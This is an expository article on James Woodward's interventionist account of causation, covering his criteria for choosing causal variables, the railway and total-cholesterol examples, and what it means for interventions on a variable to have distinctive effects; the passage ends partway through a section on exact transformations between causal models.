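# Woodward's criteria for causal variables, and how to test whether interventions on a variable have distinctive effects

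## What is a cause on the interventionist view, and why does the choice of variables matter?

Interventionism holds that a cause is something one could, at least in principle, use to change its effect. X causes Y if a suitable change to X, coming from outside the system, would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward developed the theory most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Similar ideas have long been common among experimenters and econometricians, and much of the notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

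The theory describes causation in terms of variables, which are quantities or properties that can take different values, such as a patient's blood pressure or the position of a switch. We have to choose the variables before asking any causal question, and two people who choose differently can reach opposite causal conclusions about the same train journey. Woodward has since proposed criteria for choosing variables well, which rest on his definitions of intervention and cause.

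### Observing a value and setting it

Researchers draw causal claims as graphs, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly affects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a gas grill's knob affects the gas level, the gas level and the igniter affect the flame, and the flame affects how well the meat cooks. Equations specify these effects. For example, Flame = Gas level × Igniter, where Igniter is 1 if the cook presses it and 0 if not. An effect is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, so removing the gas level would make the knob a direct cause of the flame.

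An intervention on the flame overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the grill alone. For example, someone could pour in kerosene and light it with a match. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into Flame. In the equations, it replaces the equation for Flame with a constant, such as Flame = 1 for a low flame. The meat then comes out rare, and the knob stays where it was.

The interventionist view offers a way to tell causes from mere signs. Falling air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings storms. Low readings and storms go together so regularly that a theory equating causation with regularity would have to count the falling reading as a cause of the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* lists this among the standard difficulties for such theories. Interventionists distinguish two probabilities. P(Y | X = x)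 is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)), in Pearl's notation, is the probability Y would have if an intervention set X to x.

Suppose the pressure is low one day in five, storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and the barometer is accurate when left alone. Then P(storm | reading = low) is 0.8. Now suppose someone sets the needle to "low" on days chosen by lottery. Storms follow on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 of those days, the same as the overall rate. So P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm), and the reading doesn't cause the storm.

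Air pressure is a confounder in this example, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Someone who already knows the pressure can't predict the storm any better by also knowing the barometer reading. The causal Markov condition generalizes this. If a set of variables leaves out no common causes, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Researchers who assume this condition can work out from a causal graph which correlations should vanish, and reject the graph if they don't.

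### What counts as an intervention

Pushing the needle by hand is not always a good test. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But an experimenter might freely choose to push the needle down whenever the pressure is low. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out, storms would still follow the needle's fall, even though the needle has no effect on them.

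Woodward therefore defined interventions purely by their causes and effects, without reference to human freedom. Baumgartner quotes the definition in full in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*. It sets four conditions that a variable I must meet to be an intervention variable for X with respect to Y. In a drug trial, for example, I could be a coin toss that determines who takes the drug (X), and Y could be recovery.

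1. I causes X. The toss has to make a difference to who takes the drug.
2. I acts as a switch for X's other causes: at certain values of I, X depends on I and on nothing else. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug, and in the trial they must stop doing so.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X. The trial fails this condition if the mere handing over of a pill helps patients recover, whatever the pill contains.
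4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X. The experimenter who checks the air pressure before moving the needle breaks this one.

Recent work in machine learning often requires less of an intervention than Woodward does. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026), a "hard intervention" cuts a variable off from its direct causes and lets a new outside mechanism determine its value. This corresponds roughly to Woodward's first two conditions. As an explicit simplification, the paper also assumes that each variable has exactly one such intervention, though many real variables have several.

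Woodward uses the word "cause" throughout his conditions, so he is not reducing causation to anything simpler, and some critics have called the definition circular.

### From interventions to causes

Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables V. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while further interventions hold all the other variables in V fixed at some value. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) quotes the definition of direct cause alongside a simpler notion, total cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y.

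A variable can be a direct cause without being a total cause. For example, if Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X, raising X by one unit lowers Y by 6 directly and raises it by 6 through Z. No intervention on X alone changes Y, so X is not a total cause of Y. But if Z is held fixed, Y falls by 6 for each unit increase in X, so X is a direct cause. Data on X and Y alone would show no correlation. Methods that infer graphs from data usually exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that the data show no independencies beyond those that the causal graph implies. The usual defence of the assumption, as *Graphical Causal Models* puts it, is that an exception needs an "elaborate conspiracy" among the probabilities, which almost any change to one of them would break. The assumption is reasonable when chance has set the coefficients, but less so for systems whose parts exist to compensate for one another.

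In the book, Woodward requires only that the intervention in the definition be logically or conceptually possible. For example, nobody can alter the moon's pull on the sea. There may not even be a physical process that would do so without breaking the third condition, since any body massive enough to shift the moon would probably also affect the tides directly. In Woodward's view, the moon still counts as a cause of the tides because Newtonian theory determines what would happen to them under such an intervention.

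*Interventionism*, a short critique of the book, objects to this. There is a logically possible world in which interventions on who takes birth control pills regularly change who has epilepsy. Read literally, then, the definition makes the pills a cause of epilepsy, which they are not. The natural repair is to ask what would happen under the intervention given how our world works, as Woodward himself does with the tides. *Interventionism* replies that this brings laws of nature into a theory whose appeal was that it did without them. That seems a fair objection to the theory's foundations, though it matters little to someone running a drug trial.

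Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, finds that Woodward's writings give two different accounts of the claim that X causes Y when no intervention on X is possible even in the thin sense. On the reading that best fits the 2003 book, the claim is false. By 2008, Woodward was writing that such a claim lacks a clear sense, so it is neither true nor false. On the later view, a bad choice of variables can leave a causal question without an answer.

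### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Michael Strevens objected that if contributing causes exist only relative to a variable set, then causation depends on one's perspective. Woodward replied that X is a cause of Y without qualification as long as there is some set of variables relative to which it is correct to represent X as a cause of Y. Strevens responded with the case of a bungling experimenter who gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, and heart disease goes up. He argued that if the only variables are water and heart disease, water counts as a cause, but it stops being one when hardened arteries are added. McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, defends Woodward against this argument. The experimenter does seem to have made a simple mistake, since salt affects the heart by a route that bypasses the water, whether or not the variable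 set includes that route.

Other problems are harder to blame on the modeler's mistakes, including some that arise from how finely a variable divides up the possibilities. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe a homeowner with a stuck door that opens only to a solid push. A variable P with two values, solid push (P = 1) and no solid push (P = 0), is enough to model the door. Adding a burglar alarm that any push sets off creates a problem, because P = 0 covers both a soft push, which triggers the alarm, and no push, which doesn't. There is then no single answer to what the alarm would do if someone set P to 0. A variable with three values (no push, soft push and solid push) solves the problem.

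P is called a macro-variable because it is defined as a function of something more fine-grained, here the three-valued push, which is the micro-variable. The ordinary push and the absence of a push are two realizations of P = 0, that is, two micro-level states that give P the same value. Macro-variables usually have many more realizations than this. In a photograph, for example, the brightness of each pixel is a micro-variable, and "contains a horizontal bar" is a macro-variable with too many realizations to list.

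The best-known case is a railway story by the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer throws a switch, and an approaching train takes the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. The common intuition is that throwing the switch didn't cause the arrival, but only affected which track the train took.

Actual causation concerns whether one particular event caused another, rather than whether one variable affects another in general. Testing whether the effect would have happened without the event fails when there is a backup. Suppose a gunman shoots a man dead while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first doesn't. The man would have died anyway, but the first gunman still killed him. A common remedy is to hold the second gunman's action at its actual value (he does not shoot) and vary the first gunman's action. Whether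 the man dies then depends on whether the first gunman shoots. Joseph Halpern and Pearl, Christopher Hitchcock, and Woodward all use some version of this test.

Halpern and Pearl applied their version to the railway in *Causes and Explanations* and coded the track in two ways. S is 1 if the engineer throws the switch and 0 if she doesn't, and A is 1 if the train arrives.

If a single variable T represents the track, with values "left" and "right", then the switch S determines T, and the arrival A is 1 whichever value T has. The only path runs from S through T to A, so there is no variable off that path to hold fixed. If S changes from 1 to 0, the train goes right and still arrives, so throwing the switch is not a cause of the arrival. All three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition agree on this, according to *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

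The other coding has one variable per track. LT is 1 if the train goes down the left track, and RT is 1 if it goes down the right, so LT = S and RT = 1 − S. The train arrives if either is 1. The actual values are S = 1, LT = 1, RT = 0 and A = 1. There are now two routes from S to A, and the test allows us to treat the right track as we treated the second gunman. If we hold RT at its actual value of 0 and change S to 0, LT drops to 0 and the train never arrives. Throwing the switch is therefore an actual cause of the arrival.

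Whether S is a cause of A in Woodward's general sense also depends on the choice of variables. With two track variables, S is a contributing cause of A through LT, but the route through RT hides this by cancelling the effect, much as the two routes from X to Y cancelled above. With one track variable, S has no effect on A to cancel, so it is not a contributing cause.

The two models describe the same railway but differ in which combinations of values one may set. The second verdict depends on a strange combination, in which the switch points right but there is no train on the right-hand track. Halpern and Pearl justify allowing it by treating the tracks as independent mechanisms, either of which could malfunction without the other. But as *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) makes explicit, anyone who adds a variable to a model is committed to being able to intervene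 on it. If the tracks are sound and there is one train, it is hard to see what would count as emptying the right-hand track while the switch sends the train down it.

Halpern and Hitchcock have a related worry, that separate variables for the train being on each track allow it to be on both at once. They prefer variables for whether each track is blocked. This removes the impossible combination, but whether the switch is a cause of the train's arrival still depends on the definition of causation. On the older Halpern–Pearl definition, the switch is again a cause, because if the right track had been blocked, the train would have arrived only with the switch thrown. The 2015 version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values, and since both tracks are in fact clear, the switch is not a cause.

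McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, traces the problem to what a modeller treats as possible. Two variables are appropriate if there could have been a second train, since whether one track is occupied is then a separate matter from whether the other is, but not if the modeller takes the single train as given. Experts have not converged since. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, reviews seven definitions of actual causation published by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, and shows that the two changed their minds about what distinguishes the switch from backup cases like the gunmen.

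Halpern and Hitchcock hold that nature supplies no uniquely correct set of variables, but that once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. Woodward agrees with the second point. His reply to Strevens makes the choice of variables matter more, because it implies that one variable causes another if it does so relative to even one legitimate set. If the two-track set is legitimate, the switch contributes to the train's arrival, and not just relative to that set. If it isn't, there has to be a reason why not, so we need to know what makes one choice of variables better than another.

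## Which properties does Woodward ask of a causal variable?

Woodward took up this question in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, a 2016 article in the journal *Synthese*. He assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and looks for what makes them better. His criteria include these:

- It is clear what it would mean to change the variable's value by an intervention.
- Setting the variable to a given value has unambiguous effects.
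- The variables in a set have independent fixability, meaning that it is possible to set each of them to any of its values whatever values the others take.
- The causal relations among the variables satisfy the causal Markov condition.
- The causal graph is sparse, with few arrows for its number of variables.
- The causal relationships are stable, so they continue to hold when background circumstances change.
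- The causal relationships are specific. Ideally each cause has one effect, and different values of the cause go with different values of the effect.
- People can measure and manipulate the variables in practice.

Woodward justifies the criteria as means to an end. On the interventionist view, someone who wants a causal explanation of Y wants to know how Y would change under interventions on other things. Arguing for a criterion therefore means showing that variables which meet it make such facts easier to discover or state. Woodward's argument doesn't rely on natural properties, which some metaphysicians use to choose variables and which they take to be natural independently of anyone's inquiries. It doesn't depend on all of interventionism either, because most theories of causal explanation have some use for relationships that hold in many circumstances.

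### Criteria for a single variable

Some criteria apply to a variable by itself, while others concern how it relates to the other variables in the set. Woodward credits this distinction to the philosopher David Danks. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, quotes a criterion of the first kind from Woodward, that a variable's values should be "logically exclusive", so that having one value rules out having another. She adds that the values should be exhaustive, so that whatever the variable describes always has one of them. A color variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan is exhaustive for paint chips from a factory that makes just those two colors, but not for paint chips in general.

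We can also ask of a single variable what it would mean to intervene on it. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward imagines a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. The values are exclusive, but we have no coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten. Changing a variable's value seems to require that the same individual could have either value, as a particle could be in one place or another. By contrast, we know what it would mean to alter the moon's pull on the tides.

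One could avoid the problem by treating an intervention as a purely formal operation. Let X be 1 for a kitten and 0 for a lizard, and let Y be 1 for a warm-blooded animal and 0 for a cold-blooded one. The equation Y = X then gives a value of Y whenever we set X, so being a kitten counts as a cause of being warm-blooded. Some people accept this result, but others would replace the claim with one about the genes and biochemical pathways involved, which an experimenter could alter while the animal remains the same animal. Woodward's first criterion favors the claim about genes and pathways.

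A variable can have an unambiguous effect on one thing and an ambiguous effect on another. In the example of the stuck door, setting the variable to "no solid push" had no definite effect on the burglar alarm, but it had a definite effect on the door, which stayed shut either way. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, makes the general point that an intervention on X can be well defined with respect to Y and ill defined with respect to Z. A researcher who finds a variable ambiguous in one study therefore has no reason yet to give it up in every study.

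### Independent fixability

To test whether X is a direct cause of Y, we have to change X while holding the other variables in the set fixed. If they can't stay fixed when X changes, we can't carry out the test even in principle. This is the main reason for requiring independent fixability.

Variables tied together by definition fail the requirement. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives the example of the hours a person spends each day on four activities that together fill the day. The four numbers must add up to 24, so nobody can set them all to 7 or change just one. If one activity gains an hour and another loses an hour, we can't say which of the two was the target of the intervention. The numbers are also correlated from day to day. A graph that explained this by a common cause, with an arrow from the person's decisions to each activity, would wrongly imply that separate interventions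 on the four are possible. No change of mechanism could make them possible, because the constraint is arithmetic.

If Hall's railway has only one train, independent fixability also counts against using a separate variable for each track. So does the rule about exclusive values, because a train on the left track can't also be on the right, so the two positions are values of a single variable.

Danks suggested to Woodward a way of making independent manipulability more concrete. In many causal models, each variable equals some function of its direct causes plus a noise term, as in Y = f(X) + U, where U stands for everything outside the model that affects Y. If the noise terms of different variables are independent, a shift in U changes only Y and Y's effects, much as a separate manipulation of Y would. We might therefore choose variables whose noise terms are at least roughly independent. These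 shifts aren't interventions in Woodward's sense, because they add to a variable's usual causes instead of overriding them, but researchers can look for signs of them in non-experimental data.

The 24-hour day shows how the suggestion works. The time spent on each of the four activities can be written as its average plus a noise term. The total is always 24, so the four noise terms add up to zero, and the variance of their sum is zero. If the terms were independent, that variance would equal the sum of their four variances, which is greater than zero unless every day is the same. So they are not independent. One could instead define the fourth activity as 24 minus the other three, with no noise of its own, and leave the other three noise terms independent. But then the fourth activity never varies on its own, so it is still not independently manipulable.

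### A car's position and velocity

The link between position and velocity is subtler, since a car can pass any given point at any speed. Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, describes a car driving straight towards a roadside device. In one version, the device is a speed gun that calculates the car's speed from the change in frequency of a reflected radio wave and reports whether it is above the limit. In the other, the device also uses the wave's return time to calculate the car's distance, and gives a warning when speed divided by distance exceeds a threshold. Velocity is a cause of both readings, but position is a cause only of the second.

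The car's position is its starting position plus its velocity integrated over the time since it started. Suppose it starts 200 metres from the device and drives towards it at 20 metres per second for five seconds. It is then 100 metres away, and its speed divided by its distance is 0.2. At 30 metres per second, it would be 50 metres away and the ratio would be 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, pressing harder on the pedal triggers the warning. But the pedal has changed the position as well as the velocity. To find out what the extra speed does by itself, the driver has to start the faster run 250 metres away, so that the car is again at 100 metres after five seconds. The ratio is then 0.3, which is too low to trigger the warning.

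This experiment breaks Woodward's rules for interventions, even though it looks like an ordinary controlled experiment. The driver has to match the starting point to the speed. If she chooses one and then works out the other, the first intervention influences the second, and so affects the reading by a route that doesn't go through the variable it is meant to change. If she instead writes down six matching pairs and rolls a die to choose one, the die makes the two interventions correlated. Every combination of position and velocity is possible, but two independent interventions won't reliably produce the combination she needs.

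Some philosophers would not put variables of this kind in the same model. Friend shows that this gives the wrong answer for the speed gun. In a model that includes position and the reading but not velocity, pressing the pedal counts as an intervention on position. The reading changes, so position qualifies as a cause of it, although the gun would give the same reading for a car at that speed anywhere on the road. Satisfying independent fixability here requires misdescribing what depends on what, which conflicts with the purpose of the whole list.

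Woodward made an exception to the independent fixability requirement in 2015, for cases of supervenience, in which one variable can't change without a change in another. Many philosophers think that mental states depend on brain states in this way. Under Woodward's amended definition of an intervention, an experimenter testing the effects of a mental state need not hold the underlying brain state fixed. Friend considers extending the exception to position and velocity, but finds that position would again count as a cause of the speed gun's reading. He prefers to keep both variables in the model and relax the definition of an intervention. An intervention could then affect variables other than its target, as long as the experimenter coordinates it with a second intervention that compensates. A sensible driver would do this anyway. Friend's proposal suggests treating independent fixability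 as a strong presumption that can have exceptions.

### The Markov condition and sparse graphs

Researchers who rely on the causal Markov condition have reason to choose variables that satisfy it. Badly chosen variables can violate it even when nothing is wrong with the data. Let A and B record two fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. They are independent, and recoding each one separately keeps them independent, since any function of A is independent of any function of B. But if a researcher records A and the total T = A + B, the two variables are correlated because T includes A. For example, whenever T is 2, A must be 1. Neither a causal process between A and T nor a common cause produces this correlation.

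In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward connect the Markov condition with the independence of noise terms. The standard proof that a model satisfies the condition assumes independent noise terms, so variables that pass Danks's test are likely to satisfy the condition too.

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables satisfies the condition trivially, because it implies no independencies that data could contradict. But there is one such graph for every ordering of the variables, which makes 120 graphs for five variables, and all of them fit the same correlations equally well. Correlations can rule out any of these graphs only if some variables are independent, at least given others. This is one reason to prefer variables that yield sparse graphs. Woodward also cites psychological experiments in which people's causal learning fits a preference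 for a few strong causes over many weak ones.

Using coarser variables can turn a dense graph into a sparse one. Weinberger and his co-authors point out that, because of gravity, the exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may be correlated with the position of the person at the desk. If we describe the atoms' positions only to about ten digits, or just record where the cup is, the correlation disappears.

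### Stability, specificity and practical use

The stability of a causal relationship can depend on how we describe the effect. Suppose a gene variant makes it harder to tell similar speech sounds apart. It lowers children's reading scores in a society with schools but has no effect on reading in a society without writing. Its effect on telling sounds apart is the same in both societies. A researcher who chooses the ability to tell sounds apart as the effect variable learns something that will still be true elsewhere, and is less likely to overfit, that is, to mistake an accident of one sample for a general relationship.

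Specificity comes from Woodward's earlier paper on causation in biology (2010). It combines two ideas. The first is that many different states of the cause lead to many different states of the effect. A radio's tuning dial gives finer control than its power switch, because the dial determines which of many stations we hear, while the switch determines only whether there is any sound. The second is the ideal of one cause with one effect. A drug that only lowers blood pressure is more specific than one that also causes drowsiness, and a doctor can use it without allowing for other changes.

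The last criterion is that people can measure and manipulate the variable. Woodward proposes it as a reason to prefer some variables when other things are equal. It doesn't affect what can be a cause, so his theory can still count the moon as a cause of the tides. To the objection that the criterion is too centered on human beings, he replies that scientists do choose variables this way, and that it is sensible to choose variables whose effects one can learn by trying. He adds that physics often explains why we can measure and control some quantities. The pressure of a gas, for example, stays steady long enough for us to do so, unlike most other quantities one could define from the motions of its molecules. Similarly, the distinction between work and heat is roughly one between energy that a large-scale process can control and energy that it can't.

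A gas also shows how this criterion can conflict with the demand for unambiguous effects. Setting the position and velocity of every molecule would have effects as unambiguous as possible, because no unspecified details would remain that could make a difference. But nobody can measure or set them all. Pressure is easy to measure and set, but a given pressure is compatible with an enormous number of molecular arrangements, and it is logically possible for some of them to behave differently from others. The conflict hardly matters for gases, since nearly all the arrangements do behave alike. With other systems, an investigator may have to choose between a variable with unambiguous effects and one she can measure and set.

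### Does causation then depend on our interests?

A referee objected that if the right variables depend on the goals of inquiry, and causal claims depend on the variables, then what causes what seems to depend on what we want. Woodward replied in the article that by goals he means broad aims such as explanation or prediction, not an investigator's fondness for certain variables. Once the goal is settled, the system under study determines which variables serve it. Suppose one investigator wants only to predict, another wants to explain, and they choose different variables. The first is not making causal claims. If someone took her predictions as claims about what interventions would do, many of them would probably be false, whatever her interests. Woodward also rejects the contrast between pursuing goals and describing causal relations as they really are, because describing them as they are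 is one of the goals an inquiry can have.

Woodward accepts that researchers with the same broad goal may study different things. One neuroscientist may want to know how single ion channels open and close, and another how the whole neuron produces an electrical signal. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a traffic engineer may blame a serious car crash on the design of the road, a sociologist on the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgments about the actual cause of an event are partly subjective. But the three answers could all be correct, so the example doesn't count against Woodward's view.

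The railway case is harder for him because two sets of variables give opposite answers to the same question. His reply works in such a case only if the goal of causal explanation, together with the facts about the system, favors one set over the other. Another response is to accept that causal claims hold only relative to a set of variables, as Woodward's 2003 definition of a contributing cause did before he changed it in 2008. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the earlier version. Dong also leans towards pragmatism, and would ask whether to use X as a cause in a certain type of study instead of whether X is a cause.

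### Woodward's later work

In *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), Woodward extends the argument from goals to causal thinking in general. Fischer (2023), in the review *James Woodward*, calls the approach functional because it assesses causal reasoning by what the reasoning is for. The approach also combines advice on how people should reason with evidence on how they do. The book relies heavily on the ideas of invariance, which is close to stability, and proportionality. In a reply to Hitchcock's essay *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward describes proportionality as the extent to which a causal claim represents the full range of dependencies relevant to an effect.

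Woodward's 2016 list of criteria is advice to investigators. In more recent work, he, Naftali Weinberger and Porter Williams ask what the world has to be like for causal reasoning to succeed, and several of the old criteria reappear as features of the world. Sparse graphs are possible because many variables are independent of one another. One physical reason is that forces weaken with distance, and another is that most large objects are electrically neutral, so they exert little electrical force on each other. Large-scale variables can have unambiguous effects because the behavior of many systems hardly depends on their microscopic details. For example, engineers can predict what a bulldozer will do without knowing the state of its quarks.

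They also add two features that the 2016 criteria do not name. The first is modularity, which means that some of a system's causal relationships can change without disturbing the rest. For example, heating one of two coupled springs changes how that spring responds to force, but not how the other does. The second is that the way an effect depends on its cause usually doesn't change when the distribution of the cause does. Temperature falls with altitude in much the same way whether a country's weather stations are mostly in valleys or mostly on mountains. The reverse relationship, from temperature to altitude, generally does change with where the stations are. Some machine-learning methods use this asymmetry to infer which of two variables is the cause, and they do well above chance on pairs where the answer is already known.

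Weinberger, Williams and Woodward stress in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, a short summary from 2026, that only empirical study of a system can show how far it has these features. A system that lacks too many of them may resist causal analysis even if it obeys exact laws. Their example comes from general relativity, and Woodward's encyclopedia entry describes a case of this kind. Einstein's field equations relate the distribution of matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime. But specifying this distribution already requires referring to the geometry, so there is arguably no way to intervene on the distribution with respect to the geometry. The equations would then state a law connecting the two, though neither would be a cause of the other.

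## What does it mean for interventions on a variable to have distinctive effects?

Interventions on a variable have distinctive effects if each value has one effect, different values have different effects, and changing some other variable instead would not produce the same effects. A variable can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so it helps to state them separately. Let S be the micro-state of a system, and let M = τ(S) be a macro-variable, where the function τ gives the value of M for each micro-state. For the stuck door, S is the three-valued push, and τ gives P = 0 for both a soft push and no push.

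1. Each value has one effect. If τ(s) = τ(s′), then P(Y | do(S = s)) = P(Y | do(S = s′)).
2. Different values have different effects. If m ≠ m′, then P(Y | do(M = m)) ≠ P(Y | do(M = m′)) for at least one outcome Y that the investigator cares about.
3. An investigator can tell the variable's effects apart from those of the other variables. Let N be another variable in the set, and Y₁, …, Yₖ the outcomes. Starting from M = m and N = n, changing M alone never has the same effect on all the outcomes as changing N alone. That is, P(Y₁, …, Yₖ | do(M = m′, N = n)) ≠ P(Y₁, …, Yₖ | do(M = m, N = n′)) whenever m′ ≠ m and n′ ≠ n.

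The last two formulas make sense only if the first holds, because otherwise do(M = m) doesn't determine a single distribution. The third also assumes independent fixability, since it sets M and N separately.

Woodward states only the first requirement outright. It is one of his 2016 criteria, and in *Downward Causation and Levels* he makes it a condition for being a cause at all. For example, the temperature of a gas causes an outcome only if all, or almost all, of the molecular arrangements that realize a given temperature have the same effect on that outcome.

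The requirement that different values have different effects comes from the idea of specificity. A radio's tuning dial, for example, has more specific effects than its power switch. Woodward came close to adopting this requirement in 2010, when he proposed that a good causal claim should not distinguish states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. He gave up that condition in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), in response to an objection by the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, and other values of X give other values of Y. X still causes Y, and there is nothing wrong with a claim that describes the whole relationship. The second formula is more lenient than the 2010 condition, because 3 and 22 can differ in their effects on some other outcome. If they don't, we could merge them into one value without losing anything.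 A variable that fails this requirement is therefore needlessly detailed but not misleading, whereas one that fails the first can lead to false predictions.

The third requirement is similar to the other half of specificity, the ideal of one cause with one effect, but weaker. A drug that lowers blood pressure and causes drowsiness can meet this requirement, as long as no other drug in the study does both to the same degree. Specificity comes in degrees, and *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) discusses how to measure it.

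### Total cholesterol and heart disease

The standard example of a variable without a single effect is total cholesterol, from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, HDL and LDL. In their hypothetical population, each is either low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is low and the other high. HDL affects Disease 1, and LDL affects Disease 2. The table gives the probability of each disease, with two alternative sets of numbers for heart disease.

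| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, first case | Heart disease, second case | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the first case, HDL protects against heart disease and LDL causes it. The only way to set total cholesterol is to set HDL and LDL. Medium total cholesterol carries a heart disease risk of 0.1 if it comes from high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 if it comes from low HDL and high LDL. If a treatment brings a fraction q of patients to medium through high LDL and the rest through high HDL, the risk is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), which can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall rate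 of heart disease about 48%. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could therefore lower the rate to 10%, raise it to 80%, or leave it anywhere in between.

Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. Dong points out that the ambiguity would remain even in a study without confounding or random error, because it comes from the variable itself. If someone asks how medium cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease, the answer could be the whole range, an average weighted by how likely each realization is, or "can't tell". It would be misleading to give one of the two numbers without warning that there is another.

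Total cholesterol can still count as a cause of heart disease. Low and high have only one realization each, so raising total cholesterol from low to high always lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.3. Woodward distinguishes two definitions of a cause. On the weaker one, which is the usual test, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y. The stronger one requires a pair of values such that every intervention that changes X from the first to the second changes Y in the same way. Total cholesterol meets both definitions because the change from low to high has a single effect. But if we merged medium and high into a single value, "raised", that value would have three realizations with risks of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and total cholesterol would meet only the weaker definition. Both definitions are less strict than requiring a single effect for every value. Woodward regards neither as more correct, since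 the stronger one rules out some ambiguous manipulations but also rejects many causal claims that people ordinarily accept.

In the second case, both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol give a heart disease risk of 0.3, so setting it to medium has what Spirtes and Scheines call a determinate effect. (HDL is now harmful, which is even less biologically realistic.) Different values also have different effects on heart disease, since low, medium and high give risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. But the effect on Disease 1 is still indeterminate, because medium total cholesterol gives a risk of 0.9 when HDL is high and LDL is low, and 0.2 when the reverse is true. A cardiologist could therefore use total cholesterol as a causal variable here, but a specialist in Disease 1 would need to measure HDL.

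One can use the same numbers to see when the effects of two variables can be told apart. In the second case, if HDL and LDL both start low, raising either one alone increases the risk of heart disease from 0.1 to 0.3, so someone who looked only at heart disease could not tell which had changed. Disease 1 distinguishes them, because its risk rises to 0.9 with high HDL but stays at 0.2 with high LDL. Medium total cholesterol has a single effect on heart disease exactly when raising HDL alone and raising LDL alone have the same effect on it. So the outcomes for which it is safe to combine HDL and LDL into total cholesterol are the ones that don't help to distinguish them.

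### When micro-level detail is irrelevant

Woodward treats the requirement of a single effect as an instance of a more general condition, conditional irrelevance. Suppose that a set of micro-variables and a macro-variable each make a difference to an outcome under some intervention. The micro-variables are irrelevant to the outcome, conditional on the macro-variable, if changing them makes no further difference once an intervention has fixed the macro-variable's value, provided the changes are made by interventions consistent with that value. This condition differs from statistical independence because it concerns what would happen under interventions. It is also much stronger than the claim that a macro-state can have many realizations. Medium cholesterol has two realizations in both of the cases above, but only in the second are the separate levels of HDL and LDL irrelevant to heart disease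 given the total.

Neurons provide a real example. A neuron sends a signal through a brief change in the voltage across its membrane, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's standard model of this process uses the overall voltage as a variable. Many arrangements of charge along the membrane produce the same voltage. According to the model, the differences between these arrangements don't affect the shape of the signal. They can affect other things, such as the behavior of the branches through which the neuron receives its input.

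For some outcomes there may be no macro-variable that makes the remaining detail irrelevant. Woodward mentions a model of major depression in men that includes genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent as variables. None of them makes the others irrelevant, so an investigator has to keep them all, even though they belong to very different levels of description.

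Woodward also doubts that conditional irrelevance is enough. One could define a function of a system's micro-variables that met the condition but was so scattered across the system that nobody could measure it or set it with ordinary large-scale tools. He would like to require macro-variables to have a certain coherence as well, as when a heat bath acts on all the molecules of a gas together, but he doesn't know how to state this precisely.

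### Exact transformations between causal models

So far we have looked at one macro-variable and one outcome at a time. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare whole causal models. Each model consists of equations, a probability distribution for the noise terms, and a list of the interventions that the modeler allows. The function τ turns states of the micro-model into states of the macro-model, as before. A second function, ω (omega), turns interventions on the micro-model into interventions on the macro-model. The macro-model is an exact transformation of the micro-model if, for every allowed micro-intervention i,

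τ(P_micro^do(i)) = P_macro^do(ω(i)).

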